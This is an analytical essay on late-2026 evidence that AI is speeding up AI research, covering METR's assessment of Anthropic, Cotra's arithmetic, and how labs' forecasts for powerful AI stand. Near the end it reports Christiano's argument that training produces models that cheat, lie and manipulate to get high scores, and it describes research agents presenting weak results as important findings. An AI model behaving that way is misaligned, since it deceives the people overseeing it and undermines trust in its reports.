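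Shah and colleagues used offensive cyber ability to explain why continuity matters. They hoped to anticipate it and build up detection of misuse in advance. A smooth overall index does little to help with this, because the lab has to predict the particular skill.

### The November record

The newest results reopen the question. Bogaart and colleagues reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, six points above the pre-Astra trend and about five months ahead of it. Fable 5.1 had scored 164 in September, so Anthropic's Fable series gained ten points in about ten weeks, more than Mythos gained over Opus 4.6 or o1 gained over o1-mini.

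Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for mid-November ran from about 164 to 174, which puts Fable 5.2 at the upper edge. If the old trend held, a result that high would occur about one time in twenty. There have been more than a dozen records since 2024, so one such result would not be very surprising.

Some of the ten points could also come from a change in scoring. In 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which handles uncertainty differently (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so scores from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable. A separate index makes it unlikely that the change accounts for all ten points. Fable 5.2 also took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The leader in late September, Claude Opus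 5.5, had 58.

If the score is right, the record has risen about 19 points a year since GPT-5, compared with 15 a year up to Astra. Almost all of that difference comes from one model. Anthropic hasn't published how much computation or research went into it, so outsiders can't tell whether those inputs jumped too. Todd's proposed test for Mythos applies again, and its result depends on the next major models from OpenAI and Google.

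## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Fable 5.2's score may be a lucky result on the old trend, or Anthropic may have begun to improve its models faster, possibly because AI now does part of the research. Google DeepMind called this kind of acceleration plausible in its agenda, and OpenAI's 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher depended on AI being able to do research.

A large speed-up in one part of AI development can be a small one overall, which makes the evidence easy to misread. A programmer who writes code five times faster still has to decide what to write, and a team with five times as many ideas still has to wait for chips to test them. Progress also comes from larger training runs, not just better ideas. The safety agendas depend on the overall effect, called research acceleration, which is the factor by which AI speeds up capabilities progress.

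### The developer trial

In 2025 the best evidence suggested that AI tools did not speed up skilled programmers. METR ran a trial with 16 developers, who brought 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

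The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and outside experts had predicted 38% to 39% less, according to METR's summary on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown. After the trial, the developers still believed AI had reduced their time by about 20%.

METR randomised tasks within each developer's own list, so the result can't be due to weaker programmers choosing to use AI. But the study covers a narrow case, because the developers knew their code so well that they had little to learn from an AI assistant, and the tools date from early 2025. The more durable finding is that experienced developers misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

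METR started a second experiment that August with more developers and newer tools, and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both margins of error included zero. METR considered the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. They stayed out of the study or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the experiment probably understated the benefit.

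### Anthropic's own measures

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was adding eight times as much code to the company's shared codebase as before 2025. The company conceded that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and not their quality. Outside evidence supports that caution. An informal study listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that had passed a popular benchmark's tests.

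Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with him. In a simple model, the gain depends on the share s of a researcher's work that is coding. If the other parts go no faster, eight times the code might multiply output by 8^s, which is 2 if coding is a third of the work and 1.5 if it is a fifth. If half the extra code is worthless, the useful amount rises only about fourfold, and the multiplier in the one-third case falls to 1.6.

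In another Anthropic test, one closer to research, each new model tries to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code 52 times faster in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Faster training code lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips. However, this is one well-defined exercise with an automatic score, and Anthropic's real training code presumably has far less waste to remove. Tom's Hardware also noted that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, which appeared days after the company filed to go public.

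In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also covers AI risk, describes this as work that Claude does from start to finish under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if it leads mostly the routine parts.

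### What METR found inside Anthropic

These figures all describe activity, but METR tried to measure its result. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training computation, headcount and algorithmic efficiency, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself.

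METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that team member's work.

METR judged that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Most of its team, but not all, agreed with this assessment.

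The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. METR fitted separate slopes to the scores before and after October 2025 and found that the later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old rate.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Calculating the index also requires an assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, because a rise from 60% to 80% on a test means more if the remaining problems are much harder than the rest. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. 80,000 Hours reports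 that nearly all of METR's variations still gave estimates near two, so the extremes seem unusual.

Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

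Outsiders are therefore partly relying on METR's word. One reason to trust the result is that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and later said he had been seriously wrong.

The limit to "well-specified tasks" matters because an index needs answers that someone can grade, and models may be improving more slowly at work that is hard to score. OpenAI's data on its own research tasks suggest that this gap is real, since reliability at the 80% level barely improved between March and October. METR also considered the opposite error, in which an index misses progress that matters. Progress on mathematics tests had not sped up much, yet AI had begun to settle problems that had defeated mathematicians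 for decades.

### Why the public index did not show it

The record on Epoch AI's public index stayed close to a straight line until Fable 5.2 and showed no sign of a doubling at Anthropic. Both charts could still be correct.

The AECI tracks only Anthropic's models, while the public record tracks the best model from any company, so Anthropic's line rises faster than the industry's when it is catching up with rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, or its early scores too low, either of which would exaggerate the later change. Alternatively, rival developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would have inflated their older scores and made the 1.4 too low.

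The other difference is that Epoch AI can only score models it can access, while METR had data on three stronger models that Anthropic had not released. Their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, the closest equivalent to a launch for an unreleased model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models.

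Anthropic's scores on the public index show how much of a speedup such a delay can hide. They rose by about 15 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by about 16 points a year from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1 in September, so an outsider would have seen almost no change. Adding Fable 5.2 raises the rate since February to about 25 points a year, or 1.6 times the earlier pace. The higher rate again depends heavily on one model, but it is the first public result that resembles METR's internal one.

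Toby Ord objected that the AECI may show a single jump rather than a faster trend. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. He argued that if the fit allows for that gain, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The difference from 1.9 is half a year of progress at the old rate, which is close to Todd's estimate of the Mythos jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put the jump higher and took it as a sign that Mythos might be much better than earlier models at speeding up AI research.

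Ord's reading fits well with the public scores up to September. But METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. If computation grew at its usual pace over the whole year, one very large run would bring some gains forward, and progress should then slow. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models instead made a lasting change look more likely. Ord's reading would remain plausible if those models were also unusually expensive to train, but the figures that would settle this aren't public.

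Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied to Ord that benchmark scores were the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic let it publish, not its main reason for its conclusion. This is true, but it means that critics can't test the stronger part of the case. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check the result against public data. He said he had expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

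| Basis | Anthropic's pace compared with its earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 documentation | 1.7 times |
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's AECI analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Ord's allowance for a one-off jump | About 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

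Every estimate in the table is above 1, which indicates some speedup. The public evidence alone would support a speedup of about 1.4 to 1.9 times, and confidence in a full doubling requires some trust in the nonpublic evidence METR saw.

### How much of the change AI caused

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in AI progress as of October 2026, but called this figure very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

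The case that AI caused the acceleration rests partly on ruling out other explanations. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation. According to 80,000 Hours, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, because the pace changed around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more of them. But another named hiring as probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

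Staff estimate much larger gains in their own productivity. In April, Anthropic employees reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. By October, the average estimate was about 12 times for the best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The October figures came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji.

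METR gave the polls very little weight. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. The developer trial is a further reason for doubt, since those programmers thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down. A 12-fold effect is too big to dismiss as the same kind of error, but the number is not a measurement.

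The meaning of "four times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it strictly. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, in meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. The essay calls this serial labour acceleration and says that a fourfold effect was very unlikely. Employees may have meant only that they finished certain tasks four times faster. If other work was limiting the pace of research, the company would gain much less than fourfold.

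METR's 80% figure also implies that AI alone less than doubles the pace of research when overall progress doubles. If other causes explain a fifth of the increase, progress would have run at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI raises that to 2 times the old rate, an acceleration of about 1.7 times. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling, so the difference between a doubling overall and a doubling from AI alone could affect whether the threshold is met.

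McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", and he promised the company's own analysis within weeks. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic states in its latest filing for its share offering that it has crossed the threshold, partly on the basis of what it expects from its next models. Anthropic's position agrees with METR's in direction, but it includes a forecast that outsiders can't yet check.

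### Cotra's arithmetic

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that if METR is right about the doubling, AI must be speeding up individual researchers roughly tenfold to produce it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

She starts by splitting progress into two sources. Effective compute, a measure of overall capability, is E = C × M, where C is training computation and M is the gain from better algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

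g(E) = g(C) + g(M)

If total growth doubles and training computation grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole increase. Its growth rate must rise by a factor of 2 + g(C)/g(M), where g(C) and g(M) are the earlier growth rates of computation and software. That factor is 3 if the two sources used to contribute equally and 2.5 if software used to contribute two thirds, which is the range Cotra gives.

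Public estimates support it fairly well. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the computation needed sixfold a year, which gives a factor of 2.8. An older estimate of slower progress, with the computation needed halving every eight months, gives 3.3.

The next step is less secure. Researchers need computation to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, for research output:

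R = L^α × K^(1−α)

L is the researchers' labour, K is the computation available for experiments, and α measures how much labour matters. She assumes that labour and computation matter equally, so α is one half. If K grows no faster than before, tripling research output takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. To allow for uncertainty about the doubling and AI's share of it, she uses a software speed-up of 2 to 3, which gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9.

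The table shows how the answer changes, assuming that software and training computation used to contribute equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up needed | Labour speed-up if α = 0.7 | If α = 0.5 | If α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 214 |

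At Ord's figure of 1.4, researchers need to be only about three times as fast in the middle case. The weight given to labour matters more at higher speeds, and Cotra set it at one half for simplicity. Her answer also falls if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration. Software would then have improved at 1.4 times its old rate without AI, and AI would have had to raise that to 3 times, a factor of 2.1. This lowers the labour speed-up from 9 to 4.6.

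The Cobb–Douglas function also assumes that enough labour can always make up for scarce computation. If the two are harder to substitute, some speed-ups may be impossible however much labour increases. Suppose research output is the harmonic mean of labour and computation, 2/(1/L + 1/K), and the two start out equal. Even infinitely fast researchers could then only double output, so labour alone could not produce a software speed-up of 2.5 or 3.

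AI may get around this limit by reducing the compute that experiments need. It can write more efficient training code, as it did in Anthropic's test, with a 52-fold improvement, or help researchers choose smaller and more informative experiments. Cotra's simple version leaves this out, and including it would reduce the labour speed-up it requires. This omission seems to be the weakest part of her estimate.

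Finally, she accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Before AI helped much, labs kept up with the growing difficulty by hiring more people and buying more chips. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while staff grows at about the old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more to keep progress at its new speed.

Suppose, as a rough illustration and not a measurement of Anthropic, that research input used to have to double each year to keep software improving at a steady rate. If software now improves 2.5 times as fast, researchers must at first be 6.25 times as fast, rising to 10.5 times after three months and about 18 times after six. Cotra's figure of about ten therefore fits if AI has been the main cause for a few months, but the figure would be far higher if it has been for a full year.

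Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is surprisingly close to the 12-fold average from Anthropic's staff. This agreement doesn't add much confidence, because reasonable changes to her assumptions give speedups from 3-fold to well over 20-fold, and the polls are unreliable. A more cautious conclusion is that if METR is right, researchers' work must have sped up considerably more than overall progress. Anthropic could not easily get the same effect by hiring, because a tenfold speedup in Cotra's sense means each researcher fits ten days of work and thought into one, and ten people can't coordinate as well as one person with more time.

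### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

The larger worry is that faster research will produce better models, which will speed up research further. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would strain the safety agendas far more than a steady doubling, because researchers would have less and less time to study each generation of models before it helped build the next.

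In the growth model in Google DeepMind's agenda, when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress speeds itself up only if λ (how much extra effort helps) is larger than β (how quickly ideas become harder to find).

That version leaves out computation for experiments. If experiments matter as much as labour and the computation for them stays fixed, research effort grows only with the square root of A, the efficiency of AI software. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ/2−β), so progress speeds itself up only if λ/β is more than 2. The estimates that Shah and colleagues cite did not reliably exceed even 1. Labs keep buying chips, so progress could remain very fast, but its pace would depend on how quickly they could buy them.

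Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and colleagues also concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were weak. This is compatible with METR's assessment, because AI could double the pace of research once, as people learn to use it, without each improvement making the next one come sooner. The measured doubling describes Anthropic's pace in October, while a feedback model is an attempt to predict what happens afterwards.

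Evidence from agents working alone also points to limits. METR studied the NanoGPT Speedrun, the model-training contest, because it resembles a small version of real algorithmic research and has a public record of every improvement. METR found that agents had small expenditure horizons there. An expenditure horizon is roughly the largest budget at which AI agents still make as much progress as people would with the same money. A small horizon means that agents find the cheap improvements but make poor use of the large budget that a serious research problem would require.

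This doesn't rule out the doubling, because METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people. A researcher can choose the direction, let Claude write and run the experiments, and discard the bad results. METR reported that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" in several areas. Research that still needs people for its most important steps can go only as fast as those people can judge the results. Anthropic's rising figure for work that Claude leads would be more informative if the company also reported which kinds of work Claude had started to lead.

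METR looked for other bottlenecks and saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computation or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its understanding had changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the details. METR also saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further. If the feedback is strong, the next models on the AECI should be above the new, steeper line. If they are on that line, Anthropic will have moved to a faster but steady pace, and Cotra's extrapolation will be much too fast.

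## How the stated dates for powerful AI stand

If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, its early date for powerful AI looks less strange than it did in 2025. But a lab's date is right only if the system it described exists by then. The table shows where each dated claim stood in December 2026. "Untestable" means no event could prove the claim wrong, usually because the lab wrote "could", "may" or "plausible".

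| Claim | Due | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Untestable |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, on OpenAI's own definition and measurements |
| Anthropic: "we expect" powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due, very unlikely |
| OpenAI: solve the core problems of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Not yet due, team disbanded |
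| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Anthropic: powerful AI "during this Administration" | January 2029 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI: transformative impact "within a few years" | No fixed date | Untestable |
| OpenAI: superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | 2030 | Untestable |
| Google DeepMind: powerful AI by 2030 is "plausible" | 2030 | Untestable |

### Anthropic's four properties

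For Anthropic's forecast to come true, one system must have all four properties on its March 2025 list by about the spring of 2027.

The hardest property is intellectual ability at the level of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. AI comes closest in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, and in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web reported that the collection includes a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for one special class of objects. OpenAI said that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even if many do, a system that produces this much new mathematics plausibly has the required ability in this one discipline.

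There is much less evidence in biology. Anthropic said on 23 September that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. But a Copenhagen group says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic claimed only that Claude helped. If the group is right, Claude did not make the discovery independently. One disputed case is also weak evidence about a whole discipline.

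Anthropic's list also includes computer science. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two research questions in machine learning. Experts firmly rejected both of the resulting papers, which were far below the standard of Nobel Prize-winning work.

The requirement that a system can use every digital interface is probably the closest to being met. Leading models can read images, browse the web and operate a mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's 2025 list requires only that a system can navigate these interfaces, whereas Amodei's 2024 essay required more skill than the most capable people have. In the interactive environments of ARC-AGI-3, Astra came near a perfect score only with OpenAI's own supporting software. So models may meet the 2025 requirement but not the 2024 one.

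Anthropic's description also requires autonomous work over hours, days or even weeks. METR's November results support autonomous work on well-specified technical tasks that would take a human about a week. But Anthropic described a system that asks for clarification and feedback when it needs them, "much like a highly capable employee would". The agents in the Kirgis study received dozens of rounds of feedback from AI reviewers and mostly responded by adding caveats to what they had already written.

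Anthropic did not specify how well a model must control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools, so this ability is difficult to score. Any model that writes code can send commands to a machine with a programming interface. Running a laboratory as well as a good technician would be much harder, and neither METR's software tasks nor the mathematics results are evidence of whether models can do it.

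No publicly known system has all four properties. The first is the clearest failure, because "most disciplines" needs far more than mathematics.

### Greenblatt's schedule for 2026

Ryan Greenblatt tried to make the forecast testable in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He worked from Amodei's stronger 2024 definition and inferred that powerful AI could do three things with almost no human help:

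- carry out AI research and development
- do the remote part of scientific research at any given company, in most fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely

If AI systems obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the forecast as false. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

Anthropic could object that its web post never mentioned automating office jobs. Greenblatt favors the strict reading because the company's submission closely resembled Amodei's essay, so readers would have been misled if the company meant something much weaker. The strict reading seems fair for the phrase "a country of geniuses", but less fair for the four properties alone.

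Anthropic had published almost no predictions for the months before its date, so Greenblatt wrote some on its behalf by compressing the timeline in the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60% of its original length. He had to compress it because Anthropic's date was about six months earlier than the scenario's equivalent, and he thought the real world was already about four months behind the scenario in October 2025.

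His main milestones concern engineering tasks inside an AI company, measured by how long they would take a skilled engineer new to the task. He guessed that a model's horizon on such work is about half its horizon on METR's tests. The table applies his conversion to METR's later results.

| Month in 2026 | Task length AI should usually manage, on the Anthropic schedule | METR's 50% horizon, halved |
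|---|---|---|
| March | One day | At least 8 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| June | Two weeks | No reliable measurement |
| September | Many months | About 20 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

Progress was roughly on schedule in March but far behind by September. If "many months" means at least three, the schedule called for tasks of about 500 hours, or 25 times what METR's result implies. The schedule also had AI automating nearly all research engineering by December, and rewriting the compiler for the programming language Rust from scratch a month or two before that. OpenAI reported that in October, agents completed about a third of its own research tasks lasting four to eight hours, which is far short of the schedule.

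However, Greenblatt's own expectations were too low. He read METR's trend as predicting a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached both by the spring.

The Anthropic schedule had research engineers working about five times faster by September. Greenblatt also estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%, and METR's October estimate implies that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by about that much. If his conversion is right, Anthropic's engineers were working about ten times faster, ahead of the schedule, even though AI's ability to work alone was far behind it. The conversion is a rough guess, but both could be true if people get most of the benefit by directing many agents and discarding their failures.

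That kind of speed-up doesn't meet Greenblatt's test. His schedule requires AI to do virtually all AI research without people in February 2027, and in October METR found that AI at Anthropic was well short of that. When Anthropic filed for its share offering that month, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* likewise reported that AI could not yet recursively improve itself.

Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than the Anthropic schedule. He had written beforehand that, in this case, he would move towards earlier dates and Anthropic should probably move towards later ones.

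### What Amodei says about the date now

Amodei has already changed his dates. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", but that it could also be considerably further out. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years, omitting the "could", as Anthropic's web post had.

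In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) argued that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer", which implies a window of mid-2027 to mid-2028. That window starts roughly eight months later and ends more than a year later than the one in the March 2025 web post. The two statements are hedged differently, so the comparison is loose, but late 2026 was clearly no longer the expected date.

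Greenblatt noted that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still expected powerful AI around the original date. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Clark saw about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, of an AI building its successor with no human involvement. Greenblatt's definition of powerful AI includes that ability, so powerful AI can't be more likely than the ability itself. Clark's numbers therefore imply at most a 30% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, well short of what "we expect" normally means.

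By September, Amodei was arguing for delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

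A model that starts pretraining in January is unlikely to be finished by spring. If Anthropic meets its own date, it will probably do so with a model it pretrained before January. The delay might explain a narrow miss, but not a miss of a year. The 2025 forecast also wasn't conditional on labs working at full speed.

If the forecast fails, that alone won't prove much about Anthropic's judgement. Greenblatt took "we expect" to mean a probability of around 50%, and even a well-calibrated forecaster gets about half of such predictions wrong. He thinks it matters more that Anthropic admit the miss and revise its views.

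### The forecast about code

Amodei made one forecast with a much nearer date. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) on 10 March, he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it.

The first date fell between June and September 2025. Amodei said "the code" without saying whose, and the answer depends heavily on that:

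- **All code everywhere.** Greenblatt concluded that the forecast hadn't come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated.
- **Anthropic's code in autumn 2025.** Greenblatt thought AI was probably writing a majority of the code that staff committed, and more of their throwaway scripts. That is also a probable miss.
- **Anthropic's products a few months later.** Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for them. On this reading Amodei was about four months late.
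- **Code merged into Anthropic's codebase.** In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put Claude's share at more than 80% in May 2026, which may or may not be 90%.

The forecast missed its date on every reading, then came roughly true at Anthropic, the company that made it. That is a better result than most technology forecasts get, but the version that came true covers one AI lab, while the original sounded like a claim about the world. The statement about essentially all code included the word "may", so it can't strictly fail, but Anthropic's figure two months after the date was "more than 80%", which isn't essentially all.

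The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of usefulness. In survey results that Greenblatt cites, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude sped them up by only 20% to 40%, even though AI was already writing much of the company's code. A forecast about productivity would have been harder to meet and more informative.

### OpenAI's deadlines

OpenAI's oldest deadline is July 2027, for solving the alignment problems assigned to its now-disbanded superalignment team. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself, and that it couldn't assume safety work would keep pace.

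The original announcement defined success as convincing machine learning and safety researchers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, isn't convinced. Speaking for himself in lectures that 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argued that training produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores, and that no available fix can yet be relied on to work. With seven months left, OpenAI has almost certainly missed this deadline in substance.

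In October 2025, OpenAI set newer goals of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information described them as a very specific prediction. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called them internal goals and warned that the dates "may be quite wrong", so they are closer to deadlines than to forecasts.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first. Its definition covers some research tasks that last several days but sets no success rate. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described a system for tasks that take a person a few days, so OpenAI didn't invent this standard after the fact. But the article described an "autonomous" intern, while the September definition has it working under human direction. That is easier to achieve,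 although human interns work that way too.

Most of the evidence OpenAI published is about how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per active researcher reached a record, though OpenAI noted that it also had much more computing power than before.

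None of this measures research ability. An agent that spends all night on a failing experiment adds as much to the 3.1 figure as one that solves the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly noted that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. A more persuasive detail is that attendance has declined at the office hours where several teams helped colleagues troubleshoot experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

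OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some interventions may have been answers to an agent's questions, which a human intern would also need. The analysis left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which may have included many failures.

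A few days of a researcher's work is perhaps 24 hours, three times the top of that range. Extending the curve through OpenAI's two success rates for October would give agents working alone about a 17% chance of completing a task that long. This extrapolation is crude, and people were available to help, but it suggests that the intern OpenAI announced completes multi-day tasks only sometimes. That is enough to meet the definition, so the goal counts as met.

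The automated researcher, due in 2028, is a more ambitious target. OpenAI describes it as a system that makes progress in deep learning and alignment under human supervision, and Pachocki has spoken of "a whole research lab in a data center". Meeting the 2028 date depends most on whether agents can plan at a high level, choose priorities and judge results. In August 2026, agents at OpenAI still did very little high-level planning, and people set the priorities and judged the results.

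### Giving agents a whole research project

Kirgis and colleagues tested them directly. Most evaluations of AI as a researcher ask agents to improve a number that a program can check, so they don't test whether agents can choose hypotheses or decide what would count as an answer. Other projects send AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers. Developers can report an acceptance without mentioning the rejections, and conference reviewing is noisy. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

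Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent, which couldn't look up the answer because it wasn't on the web. One question was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full web access. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

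The agents did all the engineering without human help. Their two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers were confident in both rejections, though one paper got 3 out of 4 for originality. The agents proposed research directions much like those of the human teams, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings.

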